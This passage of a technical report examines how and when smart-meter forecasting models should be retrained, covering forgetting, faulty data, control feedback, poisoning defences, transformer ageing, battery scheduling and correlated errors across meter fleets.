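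| Interval | Yearly cost of excess error | Yearly cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $5 | $37 | $42 |
| 77 days | $14 | $14 | $28 |
| 150 days | $27 | $7 | $35 |
| 365 days | $67 | $3 | $70 |

The total changes slowly around the best interval. Doubling that interval raises the total by only 25%, and an estimate of *g* that is four times too high only halves the interval, so a rough measurement is enough. *v* is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the grid uses the forecast for.

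A utility can measure *g* on a server before any device goes into service:

1. Collect at least two years of readings from a sample of homes or feeders.
2. Train a model on the first year and run it unchanged over the second. Alongside it, run copies that retrain every week, month and quarter.
3. Repeat this from several starting months. With a single start, a model's age and the season always change together, and ordinary winter errors look like staleness.
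4. Compare the unchanged model with the freshly retrained copy on the same days to get the excess error at each age.
5. Check that the excess error is larger than chance variation, and that the models beat the persistence baseline.
6. Calculate the interval, then lengthen it if it is shorter than the time needed for training and scoring.

The formula assumes that excess error grows steadily, but measurements will not always show this. For the 2019 load forecasts, excess error did not grow measurably for a year, then increased greatly by the end of the second. In such cases, it is sensible to choose the longest retraining interval within the flat period, here one year. If excess error stays near zero throughout, the utility can keep the model as it is and monitor its error.

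In single homes, drift comes mostly in jumps. If a lasting change occurs on average once every *m* days and raises the error by *J* kilowatts, the average growth is *g* = *J*/*m* and the formula still holds. But retraining every home on the same schedule is wasteful. If each home changes once every four years, a fleet of 1,000 homes has about 250 changes a year, and monthly retraining would take 12,000 runs a year to keep up with them.

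Utilities often know about the largest of these changes without a statistical test, because owners usually have to register solar panels and, in many places, car chargers or heat pumps. A registration could trigger retraining a few weeks later, once the meter has enough new readings, and infrequent scheduled retraining could cover everything else. Dasari lists combining a schedule with triggers as future work, and the approach would need testing on real homes.

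## Updates that make a model worse

The formula for the best retraining interval assumes that every update helps, but some make the model worse, even when training completes normally. The staleness test also reveals these updates, because the old model beats the new one by more than chance would explain when both are tested on the same days.

| | Stale model | Resource failure | Bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
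| What happened | The home or feeder changed after training | Training ran out of memory, storage, time or power | Training finished, and the new parameters forecast worse |
| What the operator sees | A normal device with growing errors | A restart, an error message or an old version date | A successful update |
| Remedy | Retrain | Repair the training program or its schedule | Return to the old model; retraining on the same data would repeat the mistake |

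The daily error alone can mislead an operator. During four weeks of daily updates, the average daytime error of the Mexican sensor box fell from 0.347 to 0.227 volts, about 35%. Lara Pinal and colleagues found a similar decline when they kept the parameters fixed, mainly because the weather in May came to resemble the weather in the training data. Such weather could also hide the harm from a bad update. An operator can detect that harm only if the device keeps the old parameters and runs both models on the same days.

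### Forgetting

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training set, and nothing in the basic calculation protects what the model learned earlier. Suppose a meter continues training its model every month on the latest 31 days, the length of the shorter series in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The August update can improve August forecasts and ruin January ones, because the training set contains no January days and the January errors don't affect training. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. A model trained from scratch on the same 31 days would also have learned nothing from January data.

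*ProDER* (Efatinasab, Susto and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting in a model that classifies faults, using simulated faults on a 13-node test feeder, a small standard network for research. In one test, the model first learned three types of fault and then trained on the other eight in four batches of two. In another, all 11 types were present from the start, but the data came from one zone of the feeder after another. The table gives the share of correct answers at the end of each test.

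| Training method | New fault types in batches | Known fault types, zone by zone |
|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Only the newest batch | 16.1% | 35.3% |
| Newest batch plus 363 stored examples | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| ProDER, with a more careful choice and use of stored examples | 61.3% | 61.0% |

If all 11 types were equally common, a model that recognised only the last two would be right 18% of the time. Training on only the newest batch therefore erased practically everything the model had learned before. Mixing old examples into each training run, a method called replay, recovered most of the lost accuracy. The 363 examples take up about 0.9 MB, which fits easily in the memory of Huang's meter but not in that of a meter with 192 KB.

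This test is harsher than the seasonal changes in a household's data, because each batch contained none of the earlier fault types, whereas August and January both include breakfasts and weekends. The replay results also depended on storing 23.5% of the training data, which is a large share.

He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, found more complicated results in real data. They used 23 months of quarter-hourly readings from 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers. They trained a model for each on the first 104 days, let it update itself over the next 570 days whenever enough poorly predicted readings had accumulated, and tested it on the last 31 days.

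Some of their methods use replay. Others add a penalty to the training error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new data, $\theta_i$ is a parameter and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value before the update. $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier forecasts depended on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method stores two extra numbers per parameter and needs no old readings.

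| Method | Error on the first 104 days, relative to the original model | Error on the last 31 days, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 1.0 | 16.5% |
| Penalty | 3.1 | 14.0% |
| Penalty plus some familiar recent examples | 3.1 | 13.5% |
| Replay of randomly chosen old examples | 2.1 | 15.9% |
| Replay of artificial examples that imitate old ones | 1.3 | 15.2% |
| Trained once on all earlier data | – | 14.2% |

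The two penalty methods forgot the most and forecast the last month best. Forgetting does no harm until the old conditions return, and the test month directly followed the updates. The ranking is uncertain because it rests on one month and the errors varied widely among the 95 series. Still, every method beat the model that never updated, so on average none of them had made the model worse by the last month.

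Some conditions return only after years. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses hourly load data from Texas for 2018 to 2025, and its training data include Winter Storm Uri, a cold spell that caused days of blackouts in February 2021. By the end of March 2021, a model that trained on only the latest 31 days would no longer have had the storm in its training data.

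Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, argue that extreme periods supply too few readings, too late, for reliable updates. For each forecast, their model gives more weight to past examples that resemble the coming conditions, without retraining during the event. On the extreme days in two American datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by about 4% and 9% compared with a similar model that weighs all examples equally. The abstract claims 22%, but the paper's results table does not support that figure. The gains are no larger than the reported spread in the results, so the weighting may add little. However, both models could draw on years of history, which a 31-day window discards.

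Even in ordinary seasons, the latest data may not be the best training data. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) compared 90-day training windows on a separate group of customers and grid points, then forecast autumn 2024 with models trained on the previous winter rather than the summer that had just ended.

A server can avoid forgetting by training on years of stored readings, but it will still forget if engineers choose a short window to save computing time. A meter can also keep old readings and replay them during training, since a year of them takes up little space. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025), whose tests include load data from 370 customers, reports that replay works reliably with a few hundred stored examples. *Attention-based Experience Replay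 Framework for Continual Learning* (2026) lists the drawbacks of replay as storage, the computing time needed to select examples, and the risk that old examples swamp the new ones. These drawbacks are small for a modern meter handling one home's readings, but first-generation meters that store only a few weeks cannot keep enough old readings.

### Faulty readings

A model fits errors in its training data as readily as real behaviour. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) collects published figures on how common these errors are.

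| Fault | How common |
|---|---|
| Missing readings | 0.03% in an Irish trial; 3–4% in smart-meter systems in service; 17.2% of half-hourly readings in a British panel |
| Zero values | 1.04% of customer-days in one residential programme; 6.2% of readings in one building |
| Probably the wrong unit | 7.2% of expected daily readings in the British panel |
| Readings that human reviewers marked as anomalous | 1.66% across 1,413 building meters |

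Suppose a home uses 2 kW at 18:00 every day, and the software fills the gaps from three evening power cuts with zeros. A model that minimises squared error tends towards the average, so with 31 days of data it would forecast 28 × 2 / 31 = 1.81 kW, almost 10% too low. With a full year of data, the error would be less than 1%, so faulty readings do much more harm when the training window is short. If the meter instead stores one of the 31 readings in the wrong unit, as 2,000 rather than 2, the average rises to about 66 kW.

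Errors from missing readings may not average out over the day. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values* (2026) found that missing readings clustered around 02:00 and 06:00 and between 09:00 and 11:00, and were most common in May and November. If software fills these gaps with zeros, a model retrained on the data learns a false drop in demand at those hours.

Simple checks catch only some of the faults. The data for *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) cover 38 houses over 1,861 days, with no missing dates and no negative values. Yet recorded consumption was below 1 kWh on 424 house-days, and exactly zero on only 90 of them. A filter for zeros would miss the other 334, but deleting every low day could remove real readings from days when the family was away. Clock errors are even harder to filter out, because the readings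 themselves are plausible. The Mexican sensor box checked each reading for validity and still recorded three days of readings with the wrong times.

Testing the new model on held-back readings does not reveal errors it learned from faulty data if those readings have the same fault. When false zeros appear at 09:00 on both training and test days, a model that forecasts too little at 09:00 scores better than an accurate one.

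Central training uses the same faulty readings and loses more on the way to the server. In *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (2026), communication failures, power cuts and server faults left only 20.2% of the intended 15-minute records. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) is much more complete, with at least 95% of readings present for 1,820 meters. Problems with communication over the power lines may explain some of the remaining gaps.

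The best argument for local training here is that a meter may still hold readings that never reached the server. It can also record its own power cuts and exclude them from training. But a server can compare neighbouring meters. If usage drops to zero in every home on a transformer at once, the cause is almost certainly an outage, but if it drops in only one, that home may be empty. Engineers can also notice a fault in the server's data and correct it for all homes.

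### Too little data after a change

After an abrupt change, such as a new car charger, retraining too early can replace an outdated model with one fitted to a few unusual days.

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, retrained three kinds of model on 128, 512 or 2,048 readings after each abrupt change. At one reading every 15 minutes, these samples would take about 1.3, 5.3 and 21 days to collect. No sample size was best in every case. For a small neural network, 512 readings gave the lowest error on data from a simulated chemical plant but the highest on recordings of human movement.

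They then designed a test, CALIPER, that decides when enough data has arrived without training the model:

1. After a change, the program collects new readings and looks for earlier ones that resemble the latest.
2. If there are too few similar readings, it waits.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the newest reading from what followed the similar ones. It repeats this several times, giving more and more weight to the closest matches.
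4. If the accumulated error falls steadily as the closest matches gain weight, the new data contain a pattern that a model can learn, and retraining starts.

CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed size for each dataset, and sometimes beat it. None of the data came from a power grid. The test also does not check whether the new readings cover the household's weekly routine, so CALIPER could start retraining on a Thursday, before the meter has recorded a weekend with the new charger.

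Adjusting the old model a little after every reading sometimes failed badly. On the movement data, the small neural network had a mean squared error of 412.6 with such adjustments and 7.1 with CALIPER. On car sensor data, however, a Transformer did slightly better with continuous adjustments.

Training on more data doesn't always improve electricity price forecasts. In *Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* (2025), models trained on only seven days were clearly worse at predicting highs and lows in Greece and Belgium, but windows of 45 and 60 days tended to beat 90 days in summer and autumn.

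A meter also needs readings to check the new model, and every day it holds back for the check is a day it can't train on. If it reserves 20% of a 31-day window, it has about six days for the check. Suppose the new model's true average error is 0.31 kW and the old one's 0.30 kW, and that the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.03 kW. The chance that the worse model gets the better score depends on the length of the check:

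| Days in the check | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the worse model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.012 kW | 21% |
| 28 | 0.006 kW | 4% |
| 42 | 0.005 kW | 2% |

The calculation treats the days as independent, so the real risk is higher. Starting a new forecast every hour does not give a device more evidence, because the roughly 1,000 day-ahead forecasts it could start in 42 days cover only 42 separate days. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) makes the same point about its 48,006 forecasts, which overlap heavily. It also leaves a week between the validation and test periods so that no reading counts in both.

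Central training doesn't create more readings from the changed home, but a server can learn from other homes that already have a charger and use their data to check the new model. Supporters of local training can best respond by combining the two approaches, so that each meter only fine-tunes a shared model from the utility. Fine-tuning a shared model gave the best results in the London simulation by Briggs and colleagues, but supporters who propose it accept that one home's data may not be enough.

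### Learning from its own effects

A forecast that guides a controller changes the readings the model later trains on. Suppose a transformer has a limit of 88 kW and an evening peak of 100 kW. When the forecast exceeds 88 kW, a controller discharges a battery, which cuts the peak to 80 kW. The device retrains every night on the measured peaks. For simplicity, the model forecasts the average of the last four peaks.

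| Day | Forecast peak | Battery used? | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 2 | 95 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 3 | 90 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 4 | 85 kW | No | 100 kW |
| 5 | 85 kW | No | 100 kW |
| 6 | 90 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 7 | 90 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 8 | 90 kW | Yes | 80 kW |
| 9 | 85 kW | No | 100 kW |

Customers' demand never changed, but retraining lowered the model's forecast of the peak, so the controller withdrew the battery and the peak returned. From day 4 onwards, the transformer was overloaded on two days out of every five. With a 31-day average, the pattern would be slower and harder to recognise, because the first overload would come only after 19 days of successful control.

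An ordinary check would not stop this update. On days when the battery is in use, a model that forecasts 80 kW matches the measurements better than one that forecasts 100 kW, although only the second is useful for deciding whether the battery is needed. The remedy is to train on what would have happened without control:

$$\text{peak without control} = \text{measured peak} + \text{reduction by the controller} = 80 + 20 = 100 \text{ kW}$$

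This is easy for a battery, because the device can measure its discharge, but harder for solar panels. If an inverter cuts its output from 5 to 3 kW to limit the voltage, no meter records the missing 2 kW, and estimating it requires sunlight data. Huang's team proposed solar forecasts to help the owner of an inverter make control decisions. Their models use only past output, so they would learn from the reduced output as if the sun had been weaker. The team did not connect the model to an inverter, and there seem to be no published tests of this feedback in meters, so the danger is inferred from how training works, not from a recorded incident.

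Central training has the same weakness, and it may be worse if the server receives the readings without a record of the control actions. Local training has an advantage here, because a device that controls the battery can record exactly when and by how much it intervened. But it has no record of what other devices did. If a neighbour's battery or a charging company lowers the same peak, only an operator with records from all of them can add the reductions back.

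### Deliberate corruption

An attacker may also falsify the data. *FedNIA* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the readings a device trains on, from model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training or the resulting update.

Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Short-Term Load Forecasting using Robust Federated Split Learning Framework*, simulated an attack on one participant in federated load forecasting. The damage spread through the shared model to every participant, with the mean absolute error rising to 12 MW and the percentage error staying at 100%. When the team combined federated with split learning, the unaffected participants had errors below 5 MW and 40% after ten rounds. An error of 40% is still poor, and the published figures cover only one kind of attack. The participants were also probably much larger than single homes,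 because their errors were measured in megawatts.

A server can guard against harmful updates by filtering out unusual ones or by combining updates in a way that limits the influence of any one device. If nine meters send 0.50 for a parameter and a tenth sends 5.00, the average is 0.95, but the median is still 0.50. However, legitimate updates also differ between homes, so a rule that ignores unusual updates may ignore the only home with a heat pump.

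Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026) explain in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* that carefully designed false readings look physically realistic and can pass conventional checks. Their detector separated attacks from natural disturbances with a macro-F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, a measure that reflects both missed events and false alarms. It needed only about 27 of 112 measurements. The measurements came from specialised grid instruments, however, and a household meter measures far fewer quantities. The detector also classified events on the grid and did not screen training data.

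*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier survey that found strong protections too demanding for microcontrollers. Lighter ones remain practical, such as secure boot, which makes a device check at startup that its software is genuine.

In central training, a tampered meter can also send false readings, but it has little influence on a model trained on thousands of homes, and engineers can inspect those readings. But an attacker who controls the server can send a bad model to every device. Security is one of the better arguments for a meter that trains entirely alone, because false readings in one home spoil only that home's model, although the utility may never notice.

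### Forecasts that jump between versions

An update can cause trouble even if the new model is as accurate as the old one. Suppose the old model forecasts a load of 4 kW for tomorrow at 18:00 and the new one 5 kW. A common measure divides the change by the average of the two forecasts:

$$\text{change} = 200\% \times \frac{|\hat{y}_{\text{new}} - \hat{y}_{\text{old}}|}{|\hat{y}_{\text{new}}| + |\hat{y}_{\text{old}}|} = 200\% \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 22\%$$

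A battery controller that follows both versions would change its plan although nothing in the home had changed.

Part of the movement is due to chance. A neural network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Lara Pinal and colleagues repeated their comparison with five random starts. The average error varied by about 0.055 volts across the five, more than twice the 0.025 volts by which daily updates had reduced it. Retraining that network from scratch could therefore reduce accuracy by more than a month of updates had improved it.

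In Zanotti's comparison, retraining less often made forecasts steadier, but only the shared models largely kept their accuracy. If the same holds for meters, a home has to choose between steady and accurate forecasts unless it uses a shared model.

Central training can cause the same jumps whenever the utility releases a new version, but engineers can compare the two versions' forecasts beforehand. A device that trains locally does not have to start from scratch. Lara Pinal and colleagues continued from the existing parameters and chose a small step size to avoid large changes to them. That works while conditions change slowly, but continuous adjustment is risky after an abrupt change, as its failures in Fujiwara's tests show. A device could also average the old and new models' forecasts for a few days, which would halve the jump in the example to 0.5 kW. This requires storage for a second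 small model and delays the benefit of a good update.

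## What forecast and control errors do to the grid

A forecast error affects the grid only when a person or program acts on the forecast. A 20 kW error can be harmless in one meter and overload equipment in another, depending on what the utility has connected to the model's output.

### Advice, triggers and set points

A forecast is advisory if it only informs a person. A planner can compare tomorrow's expected load with today's measurements and consult a colleague if the forecast looks wrong. Other forecasts trigger automatic actions, such as slowing car chargers when the forecast load exceeds a threshold. In direct control, the model itself sets a value, such as how much power an inverter may deliver.

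When a controller acts only if the forecast crosses a threshold, errors that don't change which side the forecast falls on have no effect. With a threshold of 350 kW, forecasts of 300 and 340 kW have the same result. But an error that moves the forecast across the threshold switches the whole action on or off. Under direct control, every kilowatt of error becomes a kilowatt too much or too little in the equipment.

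| Use of the model | Effect of a 20 kW error | Who can catch it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory forecast | None until a person acts on it | The planner, within hours or days |
| Forecast that triggers an action | None, or the full action at the wrong time | Nobody, unless the program also checks measurements |
| Model that sets a control value | 20 kW too much or too little, in every interval | Only fixed limits in the equipment |

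### A transformer that overloads unnoticed

For example, a distribution transformer might have a limit of 380 kW and a controller that slows car chargers whenever the evening forecast exceeds 350 kW, which leaves a margin of 30 kW for forecast errors. The model forecasts 330 kW, so the controller does nothing. However, ten households have bought 7 kW chargers since the model was last trained, and the load reaches 400 kW. Slowing each new charger to 5 kW would have kept the load at the limit.

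The model ran on time, the controller followed its rule, and nothing broke down, so the log shows a normal evening. The 70 kW error is 17.5% of the actual load, which is large but not extraordinary for a small group of customers.

The harm from 20 kW of overload depends mostly on temperature. Heat slowly destroys the insulation in a transformer's windings. In Wheeler, Chevalier and Pandey (2025), in *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers*, the speed of ageing depends on the temperature *T* of the hottest spot, in kelvin:

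$$\text{ageing rate} = e^{-15000\left(\frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{383}\right)}$$

At 383 K, or 110°C, the transformer ages at its normal rate of 1. Suppose the hottest spot is 80°C above the outside air at 380 kW, and that this difference grows with the square of the load. If the load lasts long enough for the temperature to settle, the ageing rates are:

| Load | Warm evening, 30°C | Freezing evening, 0°C |
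|---|---|---|
| 380 kW | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 400 kW | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 500 kW | about 180 | 15 |

Running the transformer at 400 kW for three hours on a warm evening uses up about seven hours of its nominal 20.5-year life. On a freezing evening, the overloaded transformer ages more slowly than normal. Wheeler and colleagues likewise say that real transformers can regularly exceed their rated load without ageing early. But ageing accelerates so steeply with load that one hour at 500 kW on a warm evening uses up more than a week of life.

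The team simulated 20 years of growth in heat pumps and car chargers on a Vermont feeder with 1,386 transformers. Even in the fastest growth scenario, 75% of the transformers did not age from overload, and 16% failed. Ageing came in steps, and most of the winter damage happened on a single very cold day in late November. For planning, the team assumed that a scheduled upgrade costs $5,000 and a failure costs $50,000, including overtime and the cost of the outage to customers.

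A stale forecast does little harm on most evenings but a lot on a few. Those evenings are also the hardest to forecast, because the training data contain very few similar days.

A forecast that is too high wastes energy. Suppose the transformer carries solar power from the neighbourhood back to the grid at midday, and the controller cuts solar output by the amount the forecast exceeds 350 kW. The model forecasts 410 kW, so the inverters cut 60 kW. Clouds arrive, and the flow would have been only 340 kW without the cut. The transformer carries 280 kW instead, and over three hours the owners lose 180 kWh unnecessarily.

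Needless curtailment is harder to notice than an overload, which produces a high reading. Curtailment keeps readings well within limits, and an operator could easily mistake this for successful control. Owners of the curtailed generators may notice only a slightly lower income. Geng and Gu mention a Chinese wind company that had to discard 9.1% of its output in the first half of 2023, at a direct cost of more than $42 million. They blame poor management of how the grid absorbed the power, which covers more than forecasting.

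### Learned voltage control

Researchers have tested direct control by machine learning on the bench, mainly for voltage. Zhu, Xu and Huang (2024), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Solar PV Power Regulation in a Remote Microgrid*, used data from a village in north China where people use little power around noon. On sunny days the voltage at some inverters reaches 245 V in a 220 V system. The owners then have to shut the inverters down and sometimes restart them by hand around sunset.

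The team trained boosted trees to predict an inverter's active and reactive power from 12 other measurements. In operation, a program would enter the desired voltage, and the model would return the matching power settings. The models ran on a small ARM computer board in about 0.1 milliseconds, and their outputs matched those of a PC. Their errors were 0.4–3.4% of capacity for active power and 0.05–1.7% for reactive power.

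These figures show how well the trees reproduce recorded power, but they are weak evidence of how well the trees would control an inverter. The inputs include both current and voltage, whose product is roughly the power. The current changes when the inverter follows a new setting, so the program has no correct current to enter beforehand. The team also split the readings at random, so for most test readings, the training data included a reading taken 15 minutes earlier or later.

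The recordings also mix cause and effect. The voltage may be 235 V at noon because clouds have cut solar output, or because the neighbours are running pumps. Given a target of 235 V, a model returns a blend of the power levels recorded at that voltage. On a sunny day with the pumps off, power may need to be cut much further to reach the target.

A small error can matter on a weak line. For example, if an inverter delivers 10 kW through a 0.4-ohm line with 225 V at the far end, the voltage at the inverter rises to about 241.6 V, just inside an upper limit of 242 V. If the model sets 11 kW instead, the voltage exceeds the limit, at about 243.1 V. In one day of test data, the reactive-power model produced a false spike late in the day, which the team proposed to remove with a simple threshold. Such a spike is a minor flaw in a forecast, but an inverter would act on it if it appeared in a control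 value.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Computing for Microgrid via MATLAB Embedded Coder and Low-Cost Smart Meters*, put a fixed rule for the same task on a smart-meter board. The rule, known as droop control, calculates reactive power *Q* from the measured voltage *U*:

$$Q = Q_{\min} + \frac{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}\,(U_{\max} - U), \qquad Q_{\min} \le Q \le Q_{\max}$$

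The allowed voltages run from 198 to 242 V. An inverter with a range of −12 to +12 kilovars (the unit of reactive power) would do nothing at 220 V, absorb 6 kilovars at 231 V and absorb 12 at 242 V or above. This rule needs no training, so it can't become outdated, and even a faulty voltage reading can't push the inverter beyond 12 kilovars.

The rule may not solve the problem because its derivation assumes that resistance plays a small part in the line, whereas resistance usually dominates in low-voltage village lines. If the line in the example has a reactance (its resistance to changes in current) of 0.1 ohms, absorbing one kilovar lowers the voltage only a quarter as much as cutting one kilowatt of output. The best argument for a learned controller is that it could adapt to the actual line. Neither team has reported a trial on live inverters, so this benefit is unproven.

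Inverters also affect one another. Suppose three of them share a line at 246 V, and each kilowatt that any of them cuts lowers the voltage by 1 V. Each has learned on its own that cutting 4 kW brings the voltage down to 242 V. When all three cut 4 kW at once, the voltage falls to 234 V. In the next interval, they all measure a voltage low enough to restore their output, and doing so raises the voltage back to 246 V.

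*Designing Reactive Power Control Rules for Smart Inverters using Support Vector Machines* (2019) avoids this by designing the rules for all inverters together. A central program uses an approximate model of the grid and the expected load and sunshine to design a rule for each inverter. The method worked in numerical tests on a standard feeder, but it is hard to apply in the north China village because nobody has a record of the line layout there.

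### Battery scheduling

Hertel and colleagues list storage scheduling among the main uses of low-voltage forecasts. The cost of an error in this use depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. For example, a home might need 10 kWh in the evening and have a 10 kWh battery. Power costs $0.10 per kWh at night and $0.40 in the evening, and the utility pays $0.04 per kWh for exported solar power.

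- The model forecasts 10 kWh of surplus solar power, so the battery doesn't charge overnight. Only 4 kWh arrive. The home buys 6 kWh in the evening and pays $1.80 more than if it had bought them at night.
- The model forecasts 4 kWh, so the battery charges 6 kWh overnight, and 10 kWh arrive. The home exports 6 kWh that it could have stored, and loses $0.36.

Both errors are 6 kWh, but the first costs five times as much. A model trained to penalize over- and under-forecasts equally is not the cheapest for this home, even if it has the lowest average error.

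Timing errors can be worse for the grid. Suppose a 60 kWh battery at the 380 kW transformer can cut the load by 30 kW for two hours, and the model expects the peak between 18:00 and 20:00. If the new car owners plug in later and the peak comes between 20:00 and 22:00, the battery is already empty and does nothing to reduce the overload.

Persistent errors are also a problem for batteries. If a forecast is too low at 09:00, it is often still too low at 10:00, so the errors add up over the day. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) measures this effect in day-ahead forecasts for New England and for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. In New England, the standard deviation of the daily error sum was 3.36 times what it would have been if the hourly errors were independent. In PJM, it was 3.85 times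 as large.

With an hourly error of 1 kW, the errors would add up to about 4.9 kWh over 24 hours if they were independent, and to 16.5 kWh at the New England factor. To absorb the New England sum 95% of the time, a battery would need about 32 kWh of headroom in each direction, compared with 10 kWh for independent errors. These factors come from whole regions, and errors in single homes may persist less, but an engineer who sizes a battery from hourly errors alone would still probably choose one that is too small.

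### Reserves and balancing costs

When local forecasts are wrong, actual net load, which is consumption minus wind and solar output, differs from what the system operator planned for. Operators cover the difference with reserves, which are power plants, batteries or customers ready to change their output or consumption at short notice. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) describes how operators size upward and downward reserves from the errors of earlier net-load forecasts.

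*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) notes that forecasting too much load wastes fuel but rarely threatens stability, while forecasting too little can leave the operator short of power. It measures models by the extra capacity needed to cover 99.5% of under-forecasts. A model can score well on this measure by always forecasting too much, so a check for bias is also needed.

The clearest figures for the cost of a shared forecast error come from Switzerland. About 120 balance groups there have to match the electricity they supply with what their customers use, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the economic aspects of the security of supply* (2025). On Monday, 22 April 2024, very many of them were short at the same time. The shortfall reached 1,400 MW, and the power to cover it cost about 7.1 million francs that day, according to *Regelzonen-Ausgeglichenheit* (2024) by the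 regulator, ElCom. The grid stayed stable. ElCom names errors in solar forecasts over the weekend as the main cause.

In *More control energy on account of the solar boom?* (Graber, 2025), Bastian Schwark, head of market operations at the grid operator Swissgrid, explains that most distribution companies have no real-time data from rooftop solar systems and must estimate their output. If they don't update their forecasts over a long weekend, the estimates drift away from actual production, and if several companies make the same mistake, the imbalances add up. These errors came from old forecasts, and the models themselves may have been good. Running the same model again on Sunday with a new weather forecast might have avoided much of the cost without retraining.

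The costs have since fallen slightly. Swissgrid (2026) reports that it activated 22% less secondary control energy, one of its main balancing products, in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. It says better solar forecasts reduced demand for this energy, and attributes part of the decline to a new AI system for requesting it. Suppliers pass the remaining costs on to customers through their tariffs.

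On ordinary days, the cost is much smaller. PV Tech's *Solar forecasting errors in the US lower than previously thought* covers an older Berkeley Lab study in which day-ahead forecast errors cost close to $1 per megawatt-hour in California and New England. In most years, costs rose faster than the errors. This fits the Swiss case, where a large imbalance forces the operator to buy from the most expensive plants.

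Industry figures need more caution. *When every quarter-hour counts*, a strom.ch article that quotes the co-founder of a software company, reports estimates that much better load forecasts cut a supplier's balancing costs by 8–15%. Its warning about averages is more useful. The first results looked excellent until the company broke them down by time of day and found that the forecasts were consistently wrong in the most expensive hours.

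Consistent errors are also costlier because they accumulate. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) simulated Brazil's hydropower system with forecasts that always overestimated river inflow. Over 2,000 simulated five-year periods, average operating costs were about seven times as high as under the comparison policy. The operator used up the reservoirs too early, then had to run expensive plants or cut off customers. That factor should not be applied to load forecasts, but a small battery that relies on an optimistic solar model also runs empty because it discharges too early.

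### The same error in 100,000 meters

One meter's forecast error is invisible to a system operator. The total over a fleet of meters depends less on the size of each error than on whether the errors are alike. If *n* meters each have an error with standard deviation *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,[\,1 + (n-1)\,\rho\,]}$$

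For 100,000 meters with an error of 1 kW each, the totals are:

| Correlation between meters | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.3 MW |
| 0.001 | 3.2 MW |
| 0.01 | 10 MW |
| 0.1 | 32 MW |
| 1 (identical) | 100 MW |

Independent errors mostly cancel out, because one home's forecast is too high while another's is too low. A common-cause error, which many devices make at the same time for the same reason, doesn't cancel. At a correlation of 0.1, only a tenth of the variance in each meter's error is shared, yet the total error is 100 times as large as with independent errors. The error at a single meter is 1 kW in every row of the table, so a technician checking one meter would not see the difference.

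The difference between independent and correlated errors grows with fleet size. With a million meters, independent errors add up to 1 MW, while errors with a correlation of 0.1 add up to 316 MW.

The effect of a 32 MW fleet error depends on what else goes wrong at the same time. Suppose a system operator's own forecast error has a standard deviation of 500 MW, and the operator keeps enough upward reserve to cover it in 99.5% of hours, or about 1,290 MW if the errors follow a normal distribution. An unrelated fleet error of 32 MW adds less than 3 MW to that requirement. If the same clouds cause both errors, they add directly and the operator needs about 80 MW more. On the Swiss Monday in 2024, 32 MW would have been about 2% of the peak shortfall, or about 160,000 francs of the day's cost at the average price.

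These totals matter only if equipment acts on the forecasts. A forecast error shared by 100,000 meters affects the grid if each meter controls a home battery, but not if the meters only display the forecast.

### Does local training make errors more alike?

Training each meter's model on its own readings should make forecast errors less alike when the model causes them. Under central training, every meter may run the same parameters, so one bad release can shift all forecasts in the same direction on the same night. If each forecast is 0.5 kW too low, the combined forecast for 100,000 meters is 50 MW too low. Under local training, a bad update caused by one home's faulty data affects only that home's forecast. If a tenth of the meters made the same error, the combined forecast would be 5 MW too low.

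However, local training doesn't prevent forecast errors from events that affect every home at once. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on a meter use only past solar output, not weather forecasts. After a sunny day, they will all tend to forecast another one, so if a cloud front arrives, their forecasts will all be too high at the same time.

Local training can also create new common causes of error, because the meters would run the same training program with the same settings, probably on the same night. A programming mistake that appears only on 29 February, or a training window too short to contain a winter, would affect every model in the fleet, and the utility would have no single model release to inspect or withdraw. Federated learning returns to a shared model, and with it most of the shared error.

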